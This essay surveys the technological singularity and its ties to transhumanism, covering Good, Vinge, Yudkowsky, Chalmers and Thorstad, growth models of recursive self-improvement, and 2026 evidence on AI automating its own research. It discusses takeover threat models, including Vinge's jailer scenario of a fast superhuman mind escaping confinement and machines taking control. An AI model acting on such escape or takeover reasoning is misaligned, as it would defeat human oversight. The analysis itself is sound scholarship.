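# The technological singularity as a transhumanist goal, and whether it would make humanity obsolete

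## What the singularity and transhumanism are, and what "obsolete" can mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which smarter-than-human intelligence drives progress so fast that past experience no longer helps us predict what comes next. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. The two ideas have different origins, and many people hold only one of them, but since the 1990s many transhumanists have expected the singularity to bring about most of what they want. Their critics reply that it could also make humanity obsolete. That dispute depends partly on what machines will be able to do and partly on what "obsolete" means, since people use the word for at least four different outcomes.

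### Where the word "singularity" comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. The Polish mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), a memoir of the mathematician and early theorist of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

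The wording is Ulam's, although *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) repeats the common story that von Neumann spoke these words. Ulam wrote them after von Neumann's death, summarizing one of their many conversations in a single sentence that does not mention intelligent machines.

Fisher and Severini also point to a forerunner whom most accounts leave out, the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 he based a "Law of Acceleration" on the rate at which coal extraction doubled. He later extended the law to thought itself, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Coal output has not followed such a curve, which is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating one growth rate over a century.

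The British statistician I. J. Good explained why progress should run away, which neither Adams nor Ulam had done. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966, usually cited as 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

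*A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) quotes the passage but stops just before Good's proviso that the machine must tell people how to control it. The proviso makes Good's promise depend on a problem he did not solve. People would have to trust the machine's advice about controlling it before they had any independent way to check that advice. Good still opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

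### Three ideas under one name

By the 2000s people were using "singularity" for several things. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that they were mixing up distinct ideas. He was a founder of the Singularity Institute, which set out to hasten the singularity and later came to oppose the race to it. Yudkowsky (2007) separated three of the ideas, each with a modest form and a strong one.

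Accelerating change is the idea that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change next. The strong form of the idea is that this change follows smooth curves, which forecasters can use to predict when a given technology will arrive. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who forecasts that people will merge with AI by 2045, reasons this way.

The horizon idea starts from the fact that human brains have produced all social and technical progress so far, and holds that once something smarter takes over that role, the future will differ in kind from anything people have known. Yudkowsky credits this idea to Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer and computer scientist whose 1993 essay popularized the word "singularity". In its strong form, the idea is that nobody can predict anything beyond the horizon, just as you could not predict the chess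 computer Deep Blue's moves unless you played as well as it did. The chess example supports this claim less than it seems to, because a weak player who cannot foresee Deep Blue's moves can still be quite confident about who will win.

Yudkowsky's strong form of the intelligence explosion, Good's mechanism, adds a condition from nuclear physics that each improvement in intelligence must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement leads to an average of 0.9 others, the series 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 10, and the process dies out. If the average is 1.1, a single round produces about 117 improvements after fifty rounds, and growth continues until some physical limit stops it. Yudkowsky offered no measurement of the real average, but he argued that if it exceeds one, progress would move at the pace of transistors rather than neurons.

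On Yudkowsky's account, the three ideas support one another in their modest forms but tend to conflict in their strong forms. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law (roughly, that computing power doubles every eighteen months to two years) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. They would be predicting what lies beyond the horizon, which the strong horizon claim rules out. They would also be assuming that progress will keep to its old curve, when an intelligence explosion would make it much faster.

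These distinctions matter for obsolescence because accelerating change could continue for a long time with people still directing it, whereas the intelligence explosion includes a mechanism by which they fall behind. Anyone who accepts the strong horizon claim has as much reason to distrust confident promises of paradise as confident predictions of doom, because both describe what comes after the singularity.

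The term is now used even more loosely. Fisher and Severini count nine overlapping theories of the singularity and treat the merger of human biology with machine intelligence as one of the most consequential. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", but described the change as "one crazy exponential" curve with no decisive tipping point. In this sense, the word means little more than accelerating change, and a person could agree with Altman without expecting anything Good or Vinge described.

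### What transhumanists ask for

The biologist Julian Huxley, the first director-general of UNESCO, popularised the word "transhumanism", although the Canadian philosopher William Douw Lighthall had used it in 1940. In *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted in 2015), Huxley compared humanity to a man appointed managing director of the business of evolution without being asked whether he wanted the job. The job is to realise human possibilities as fully as possible. Huxley thought that even the luckiest people live far below their capacity, and he proposed better education, handsome towns, limits on population growth and techniques of spiritual development. The essay does not discuss intelligent machines. Huxley described the goal as "man remaining man, but transcending himself", but he also expected a new kind of existence, as different from ours as ours is from Peking man's. He evidently thought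 that people could change a great deal and still remain human.

The philosopher Max More gave "transhumanism" its modern, technological sense, according to Philosophy Now's *A Philosophical History of Transhumanism*. More's *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* repeats his 1990 definition, under which transhumanists want to use science and technology to continue and speed up the evolution of intelligent life "beyond its currently human form and human limitations". This goes further than Huxley did and makes room for the posthuman. A posthuman is descended from or made by humans, but its capacities exceed the human range so far that "human" no longer fits. If intelligent life moves on to such a form, it is an open question whether humanity has succeeded or ended.

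More's followers called themselves Extropians, after "extropy", their term for a measure of intelligence, information, vitality and growth. Telepolis' *From Human to Posthuman* gives their stated values as boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. The movement stayed small. Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* puts the circulation of their magazine at several thousand subscribers before the magazine moved to the web in 1997. But it also links the movement with well-known figures in AI and robotics, including Marvin Minsky, Hans Moravec and Kurzweil, so people who wanted to outgrow the human body were in contact early on with people who expected to build minds.

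In 1998 an international group of 22 people, including More and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, drafted *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998). Others revised it over the years, and the board of Humanity+, a transhumanist organisation, adopted a version in 2009. That version expresses the hope that people will overcome ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and confinement to Earth. It favours giving individuals wide personal choice over techniques such as life extension, aids to memory and concentration, reproductive technologies, and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), without requiring anyone to change.

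In the same text, Baily and colleagues are more worried about the future than the movement's reputation would suggest. They accept that some realistic scenarios lead to the loss of most or all of what people value, and they want urgent, well-funded work on reducing existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or its future). They also care about the well-being of all sentient beings, including future "artificial intellects". This could have an uncomfortable implication, because someone who gives artificial minds full moral weight has one less reason to object if such minds inherit the world. The Declaration stops well short of this conclusion, and its signatories ask for solidarity with all people.

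### Why many transhumanists joined the two ideas

The Transhumanist Declaration does not mention a singularity, and its aims do not depend on one. Doctors might slow ageing, and engineers might build memory aids, over two or three centuries of ordinary research. A singularity does not require transhumanism either. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on anyone wanting to live longer, and a person can expect such an explosion and dread it. When Bostrom surveyed transhumanists in 2005, some considered the singularity likely, while others thought it more probable that progress in AI would never bring any very sudden and dramatic change.

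The singularity appealed to many transhumanists because it promised rapid progress. Before his better-known paper, Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, imagined that after the explosion people would hand over "all the problems of science and technology" to machines. These problems include ageing, the repair of a frozen brain, and mind uploading, which means copying or transferring a person's mind to a computer by reproducing the working of the brain. If machines did research a thousand times faster than people do, they would complete a century's worth in about five weeks. A woman of sixty who would rather not die could then hope to benefit from the research herself, instead of leaving its benefits to her descendants. This speed also explains the appeal of becoming a singularitarian, someone who thinks the singularity is possible and desirable and works to bring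 it about safely. On this reasoning, work on every other transhumanist goal can wait until machines are able to do it.

The five-week figure is too optimistic, however, because a trial of an anti-ageing drug has to wait for its subjects to grow old, unless the machine finds a way to predict the result. A superintelligence (an intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field) might still shorten the wait a great deal. The larger problem is that the whole programme then depends on Good's proviso. A transhumanist who relies on slow medicine risks dying too early, while one who relies on superintelligence risks everybody's future on whether the machine serves human ends.

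### Four ways of being obsolete

A typewriter becomes obsolete when something else does its job better. People are not tools with a job to do, so we need to clarify what "obsolete" means for them before we can say whether a singularity would make them obsolete.

Obsolescence can mean *replacement*, in which humans die out and machines remain. For example, in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), which introduced the word "robot", a workforce of robots destroys the people who made it.

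"Obsolete" can mean *redundant*, where humans live on but no task needs them. In a town like this, machines would grow the food, set broken bones and teach the children, all better and more cheaply than any resident could, while the residents went fishing. Good distinguished this from replacement in 1959. He expected that people would no longer need to work, and treated as a separate question whether the result would be "a Utopia" or the extermination of the human race. He thought this would depend on how the machines handled matters, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

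A third fate is *loss of influence*, in which humans live on but no longer decide how the world goes. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". This could happen without a seizure of power. For example, a parliament might still vote on the budget each year but always approve what an AI system drafts, because no member can follow the draft and the members have learned that amending it wrecks the economy.

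The remaining sense is *absorption*, where humans continue only as parts of machines or in machine form. This would happen if everyone eventually had their brain scanned and their body died, leaving only a copy run by a computer. A person with a hearing implant has not been absorbed, because they don't exist only as part of a machine.

A future can have one of these without the others. If the people in the fishing town own and control the machines, they are redundant but still in charge. In a warehouse where a program assigns all the work and people carry the boxes, the workers are needed but have no say. Uploaded people might do all the work and hold all the power, which would be absorption without redundancy or loss of influence. Replacement rules out redundancy and lost influence by definition, since both require living humans, but either could come first and make replacement easier, and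 people in both states would be badly placed to object to it.

The boundary between absorption and replacement is the hardest to draw, because it depends on whether the copy in the computer is the same person who was scanned. If it is, humanity has changed its form in a world of uploads, but if it is only a good likeness, the people who were scanned have died and copies have replaced them.

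## Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay and the argument that machine intelligence would run away

All four kinds of obsolescence appear in the essay that made the singularity famous. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that technology would soon create minds greater than human ones, and the change would be as large as the rise of human life on Earth. Good had already explained how one clever machine might lead to cleverer ones. Vinge gave the event a date and argued that nobody could prevent it. He was also more pessimistic than Good about what might happen to people, because he thought such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

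### Four routes and a date

Vinge saw four ways a superhuman mind might come about. Computers might "wake up". Large networks might wake up together with their users. Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the brain directly. Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since only one has to work. However, the first three all depend on better hardware, so they would have stalled together if chips had stopped improving.

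Vinge also based his forecast on hardware, extending decades of steady improvement in computers to predict greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. So Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years away.

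You can get a date from the curve only if you know how much computing a brain does, and in 1992 experts disagreed widely. At a workshop that year, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assume, and that the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. At one doubling every two years, the smaller gap would close in about 20 years (2012) and the larger one in about 66 (2058). Vinge knew about this disagreement and described how the singularity might fail to happen. Hardware would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further progress, and people would have some very powerful machines that never "woke up."

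### Why Vinge thought nobody could stop it

Vinge held that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understands the threat and fears it. He argued that each advance in automation brings an advantage in business, war or even art, so a country that forbids the work only ensures that somebody else gets there first. Fisher and Severini call this the "competition explosion" and count it as a separate mechanism from the intelligence explosion, because it is a claim about human society rather than machines. They also note that it led Vinge to treat the outcome as inevitable, while Bostrom and others treat it as only likely.

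I think "inevitable" is stronger than the argument supports. Competition makes a ban hard to keep, but how hard depends on how easily rivals can cheat and whether they believe winning would benefit them. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons is a mixed precedent. Most states have not pursued such weapons, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly kept making them.

Vinge also doubted that the obvious safety measures would work. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines and examining their results before using them. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. Five years of planning an escape would take less than three minutes of the jailers' time. He also thought that any built-in rules strict enough to work would make a machine clearly inferior to one without them, so rivals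 would build the unrestricted version.

The jailers in this example face only what Vinge called "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind running very fast. "Strong superhumanity" would be a different kind of mind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at a human insight. Vinge thought many speculations about superintelligence imagined the weak kind, but the strong kind was a better guide to what would follow.

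### Amplifying people instead

Vinge had hoped for a safer way to reach the same point, which he called Intelligence Amplification, or IA. The term covered any improvement in how people get and share information, up to direct links between brains and computers. He expected IA to be much easier than AI, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans, and building on a working mind should be easier than working out what a mind is and then making one. In 1993 he already thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test.

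Vinge's suggestions for research were mostly modest. He wanted chess tournaments open to teams of a human and a computer, software that takes guidance from its user as well as giving it, and networks that help a group think better than its members do alone. His more ambitious ideas included nerve-to-chip connections for artificial limbs, and an interface that, even at 100 bits per second, would help stroke victims who would otherwise be limited to choosing from menus. He also proposed experiments on animal embryos, on the theory that a brain that develops with a dense grid of electrodes might learn to use it.

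Intelligence amplification (IA) appeals to transhumanists because people take part in the transition instead of watching it. But Vinge warned that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", whose members would keep the rivalrous instincts that humans evolved over millions of years. A machine mind designed from scratch might be kinder. IA, though the easier route, could therefore leave unamplified people no better off under superhuman humans than under superhuman machines.

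### What would end

After the singularity, Vinge wrote, "We will be in the Posthuman era." He described several ways the human era might end. He expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs along the way, until the old predictions of technological unemployment finally came true. He also considered physical extinction possible, and cited Drexler's remark that governments with enough technology might decide they no longer needed citizens, a case of what the previous section described as redundancy leading to replacement.

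Vinge thought extinction might not be the most frightening outcome. A posthuman world would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, as components of larger ones. Some might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very humanlike, but so single-minded about their task that today they would be in a mental hospital. They might not be flesh and blood, yet they might be the closest thing left to what we now call human.

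His best case is also unsettling. People would become their own successors, those who chose not to change would be treated well, and anyone could live for as long as the universe allowed. But after a few thousand years, a mind that never grew would be more like a repeating tape loop than a person, and one that kept growing would eventually look back at the person it started as and might feel it had very little in common with them. If so, even someone who got what transhumanism promises might not survive in the sense they cared about.

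### The 1998 exchange about the aftermath

Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued for two weeks on the Extropians' email list about whether we can say anything about life after the singularity if posthumans will be to us as we are to insects. Vinge joined in. Hal Finney, a programmer, took the comparison with insects literally. An insect's instincts amount to a rough model of its world, which includes people. Butterflies treat a human as a large animal to avoid, and lice and cockroaches have thrived alongside us. These insects don't understand human society, but they predict the part of human behaviour that matters to them. Finney thought we might be able to predict posthumans in the same way, perhaps by reasoning from general principles of selection and evolution.

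This shows that an intelligence far beyond us could still be partly predictable, but that is little comfort. A butterfly's rule about large animals doesn't help it when someone builds a car park on its meadow, and our partial predictions may be no more help against human obsolescence.

The economist Robin Hanson was more interested in how fast progress would be. Vinge had suggested that it would speed up dramatically once machines could run simulations faster than brains can. Hanson replied that economic growth had sped up enormously over the previous hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much change in economic growth. Finney answered that computers might still have been too small a share of the world's total thinking to matter. Hanson said that even if computing power came to dominate the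 economy and kept growing at its usual rate, the economy would double perhaps every two years. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but he wasn't sure it was fast enough for what Vinge had described.

In his reply, Vinge reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued, and that the progress which followed would be harder to understand than earlier advances. He considered everything else speculation, which he enjoyed but thought he had no business doing. Among the outcomes he would bet on, he listed a very sudden takeoff first and no singularity second, because people would fail to manage the complexity of software. Hanson then gave up. As far as he could tell, Vinge's "singularity" just meant that big changes will come when we get superhumans, and Vinge would not defend his more dramatic opinions about timing and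 speed.

In the part of the exchange that bears on absorption, Michael Lorrey suggested that the singularity is a horizon that recedes as people get smarter, so nobody reaches it. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman might see it that way. But he thought "horizon" implied that the same person would be there throughout, and he compared the change to a four-cell embryo becoming a child. Calling the embryo "enhanced" seems to understate that change.

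### The growth equation

Hanson found one argument for explosive growth that was definite enough to examine, which was Yudkowsky's. In Yudkowsky's scenario, human researchers double the speed of computers every two years until computers take over the research. Each doubling then makes the researchers think twice as fast, so after the first, the doublings take one year, six months, three months and so on. These times add up to a finite total, by the end of which speed is, on paper, infinite. Hanson objected that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching cut in the doubling time of computers, and that nobody would expect to halve that time by doubling the number of researchers next year. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the scenario as an illustration of positive feedback, not a forecast.

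The disagreement can be reduced to one number. Let I stand for machine intelligence, or for any ability that helps to improve machines, and suppose it grows according to

dI/dt = k·I^φ

The left side is the speed of improvement, k sets the initial speed, and φ measures how strongly the level already reached affects further progress. The three standard cases below assume I = 1 at the start and k = 0.1 a year.

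| Year | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | – |

When φ is 1, growth is exponential and intelligence doubles about every seven years. When φ is 0.5, the solution is (1 + 0.05t)², so intelligence keeps growing but each doubling takes longer than the last. When φ is 2, the solution is 1/(1 − 0.1t), which diverges at year 10. Yudkowsky's scenario is of this last kind. In reality some physical limit would stop the growth, but possibly far above the human level.

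For any φ above 1, the curve diverges at year 1/(k(φ − 1)). With φ = 1.1, that is year 100. At year 10, intelligence is 2.87, compared with 2.72 for plain exponential growth and 2.59 for φ = 0.9. Our measures of intelligence are too rough to tell these apart, so data from the first ten years would not show whether growth was going to explode, continue steadily or gradually fade.

In AI research, φ combines two opposing effects. More capable systems can do more of the research, so suppose that total research effort rises as I^a. Researchers also make the easy discoveries first, so suppose that the effort needed for each further doubling rises as I^b. Then φ = 1 + a − b, and growth runs away only if a is greater than b, meaning that AI adds to research effort faster than the research gets harder. If a fixed number of people did all the research, a would be zero, and φ would be below 1 whenever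 ideas got harder to find.

### Chalmers's premises

Vinge had declined to turn his opinions into an argument, and the philosopher David Chalmers did it for him. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke the case into steps so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. His "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far above that person as the person is above a mouse. The argument has three premises:

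1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

Chalmers concluded that superintelligence will exist within a few centuries, but he qualified every line of the argument with the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to go ahead. He also defined intelligence by behaviour, so denying that the machine is conscious is not enough to refute the argument.

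Chalmers based his main argument for the first premise on brain emulation. He argued that the brain is a machine, that we will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that such a simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. His second argument was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that intelligence may almost never evolve. We would still find ourselves on one of the rare planets where it did, because nobody exists on the others to notice. Chalmers took this objection seriously enough to rely more on emulation.

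The second premise depends on whether people first produce human-level AI by a method that is easy to extend. Human reproduction makes human-level intelligence, but Chalmers observed that better sex wouldn't produce genius babies. Emulation has a similar problem, since copying a brain more exactly doesn't make it cleverer. Machine learning is easier to extend, because researchers can usually improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer. Companies have built the leading systems of 2026 with machine learning, so this premise looks safer than it did in 2010. Chalmers also considered Vinge's preferred route, enhancing human brains, and expected it to be at best a first stage. A biological core would limit a system's speed, and systems without one would eventually overtake it.

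The runaway growth comes from the third premise. If the first AI+ system, AI₁, is more intelligent than its creator, AI₀, by an amount δ, and each system can build another that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ, then intelligence increases without limit through AI₂, AI₃ and so on, and eventually reaches AI++. This assumes what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

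If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original. If the gains halve each time, so that a 10% improvement is followed by 5% and then 2.5%, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it began. In the first case, φ is 1 if each generation takes the same time to build, and greater than 1 if better machines finish the design work sooner.

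Chalmers regarded diminishing returns as the most serious obstacle of this type, but he thought the thesis was plausible. In his view, a 10% improvement in intelligence might well lead to breakthroughs that make the next improvement larger than 10%. He wrote that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer and an average person could design nothing of importance.

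The argument also works without treating intelligence as a single thing, as long as some ability G helps create systems with more of G, and other abilities we care about increase with it. Programming might be such an ability, but Chalmers left open whether better programmers would also be better at physics, making peace or being happy. He thought that if there were no singularity, the most likely reason would be that people, or the machines themselves, chose not to continue. When he raised the idea of preventing AI+ with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would probably not try, because a foreign power might then get there first, which is Vinge's argument from competition.

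Chalmers, in a later reply also called *The Singularity*, answered 26 commentaries on the paper. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that if each improvement is exponentially smaller than the last, the series converges. That's true, but the argument assumes that each step has a minimum size, so the objection amounts to doubting the proportionality thesis. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that nobody had examined the thesis itself, since he thought the prospects for a full singularity might largely depend on it. He also repeated a parody he had heard from a teacher in Berkeley, in which a superteacher is someone who can teach better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train still better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Most people will feel that this argument fails somewhere, probably because a brain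 can only take in so much. A defender of the singularity has to explain why designing machines does not have a similar limit.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) took up the question that the commentators had left alone. He accepts for the sake of argument that machines have general intelligence and may come close to ours, but doubts that they would then improve as fast, and for as long, as the hypothesis requires. In Bostrom's best-known model, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level just before month 18, and goes to infinity at month 18. Thorstad thinks such a claim needs correspondingly strong evidence, because fast growth so often stops. In 1960, a well-known extrapolation had world population becoming infinite by 2026, but by 2019 the United Nations was projecting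 that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad's main reason for expecting AI to slow down too is that good ideas get harder to find. Research is like fishing in a pond without throwing anything back, so the easiest fish go first. In the 1950s a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to over forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by adding people and money. Thorstad adds that cleverer researchers would not escape the problem, since the shortage of easy discoveries doesn't depend on who is looking for them.

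The semiconductor figure weakens the case for runaway growth less than it seems to. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times over that period, so each doubling took only about 15% more effort than the last. This makes b roughly 0.2 in the growth equation. If every doubling in machine ability raised total research effort by more than 15%, a would be greater than b and growth would run away despite the diminishing returns. Thorstad acknowledges that several models of runaway growth already include falling research productivity. Diminishing returns alone can't settle whether growth would run away, but they are a reason to estimate a and b.

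However, this calculation equates transistor counts with intelligence, which Thorstad separately disputes. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence behaves this way, b is at least 1 and a runaway becomes much harder to achieve. He adds that anyone who equates the two must believe that computers became 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022.

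I'm less sure about this objection, because it depends on the scale. Chess ratings are roughly logarithmic, so every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, and a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Chalmers had noticed the general problem that any measure of intelligence on which his argument works can be rescaled into one on which it fails. We need to know how much research the next system can do, which neither transistor counts nor chess ratings measure.

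The objection from bottlenecks avoids this problem. If you can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the last tenth, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. AI research needs chips, power stations and factories as well as ideas, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. This seems to me his strongest point against a takeoff within days or weeks. It is weaker against a takeoff over years, because people and machines would have time to work on the bottlenecks. A tenfold speed-up would also still be large, fitting a decade of research into a year.

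Thorstad's reply to the Turing example is convincing. The example is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when hardly anyone had started looking for ideas in the field, so it doesn't show what happens after many rounds of improvement. Using it as evidence also confuses intelligence with design ability. Many people in Turing's day probably had greater general intelligence than he did but could not have designed a computer.

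Chalmers has two fallback arguments. The first is that the proportionality thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence, which might be 100. The second is that machines may keep getting faster even if their intelligence levels off early. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. For the question of obsolescence, this second argument matters more than whether the original one holds. People could lose their jobs, or their influence over decisions, to a very large number of fast machines that were each only about as clever as a good engineer.

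Thorstad believes it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false. His arguments support only the weaker claim that nobody has shown φ to be above 1 and likely to stay there, but this still leaves Vinge's confidence unsupported.

### The evidence from 2026

Until recently, AI systems contributed so little to AI research that people could do little more than argue about analogies. The systems now contribute enough to provide evidence, although much of it comes from the companies that build them.

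*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes feedback loops from self-sustaining acceleration, which people often confuse. A feedback loop exists whenever a system's output today becomes an input to the system tomorrow, and AI has had such loops for a long time. (Damien Sullivan made much the same point in the 1998 exchange when he noted that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next and got steady exponential growth from it.) Acceleration is self-sustaining only if AI systems are enough to speed up progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. If we measure progress in percentage terms, this corresponds to φ being above 1 while k stays fixed. According to the paper, whether fully automating AI research would produce such an acceleration depends on how strongly each input affects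 the output, though some writers have assumed that automation would guarantee it.

Their definition makes most of the recent evidence hard to interpret. AI companies have kept buying more chips and hiring more people as their systems have improved. Both raise k, and a rising k can look just like a high φ.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published the most about its own position. Its *When AI builds itself* cites some outside tests. On CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results, AI systems went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to saturating the test fifteen months later. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Both results concern what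 the models can do, and Anthropic acknowledges that they don't measure how much faster AI development has become.

We have to rely on Anthropic's own figures for that. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* put the share of code Claude writes at 80%, while The Decoder's headline about the same document put it at over 90%. In September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic was assessing itself, using a measure it chose, data it supplied and ratings made by its own models. The rise is large enough that it probably reflects a real change, but I would not put much weight on the exact number.

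Even taken at face value, 26% is far from a runaway. Suppose the figure measures time, the tasks follow one another, and Claude's 26% became instantaneous. The other 74% would still take as long as before, so the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this kind of limit. The Next Web reports that as Claude produces more code, the people who review it have become the constraint. This is Thorstad's bottleneck, in one of the companies most likely to overcome it. It may not last, since AI could also take over code review.

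Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), independently tested the harder part of the work. They took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave AI agents the central research question of each, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Each paper's authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but could not make substantial progress on the research questions. The design is good because the agents could not have found the answers online and the graders knew the problem thoroughly. But two papers are a very small sample, authors may grade work on their own subject harshly, and the companies have released stronger models since the study came out in July.

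If the result holds up, it looks like the gap Chalmers allowed for between one ability and another. Programming ability could grow very fast, with each gain speeding up the next, without improving the judgement needed to see which experiment is worth running. Research would then speed up until it was limited mostly by a shortage of good questions.

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman believes this gap will last. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he accepts that existing systems can improve parts of their own machinery. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes, some of which make it better at further rewriting. But he compares this with seventy years of attempts to make life from ordinary chemistry, in which scientists have produced many of the components but never got them to sustain one another. He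 also asks what target a machine could have optimised to discover calculus or quantum mechanics, since current systems pursue objectives that people give them and a scientific revolution changes the objectives.

The challenge is fair, but people didn't discover calculus by optimising for it either. Evolution selected only for survival and reproduction, and it still gave them brains that could do calculus. Klainerman was also writing in October 2026, just after OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts of AI-generated mathematics. He accepts that many of the claimed results are correct, but argues that proving theorems is not the creative core of mathematics. He may be right, though a critic might reply that what counts as the core has shrunk since machines learned to prove theorems.

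Anthropic describes three possible futures, according to The Decoder. In one, progress stalls because the curves flatten or because energy and chips run short. The company considers this unlikely, since it sees no flattening so far. In another, AI improves itself fully, as Good and Vinge expected. In the third, which Anthropic thinks it is on course for, efficiency keeps rising while people continue to set the direction, and a company of 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. This could happen without a runaway, and φ could stay below 1 throughout. The 100 people would have more influence than almost anyone before them, and the 9,900 no longer needed for that work would have to find other work.

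## Hans Moravec's "Mind Children" and the transfer of minds to machines

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that robots would match human abilities within about half a century, then outcompete and replace people rather than remain under their direction. He thought people should regard these robots as their descendants. Individuals who didn't want to be left behind could transfer their own minds into machines.

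### Robots as descendants

In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) used the retina to estimate the computing power needed to match a human brain. He counted about a million nerve fibres leaving the eye, each carrying ten results a second. A computer-vision program needed at least 100 instructions to produce one such result, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume. Moravec chose a compromise factor of 10,000, which gave ten trillion instructions a second for a brain. The cost of computing was falling a thousandfold every twenty years, so he expected a supercomputer to reach that figure in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty.

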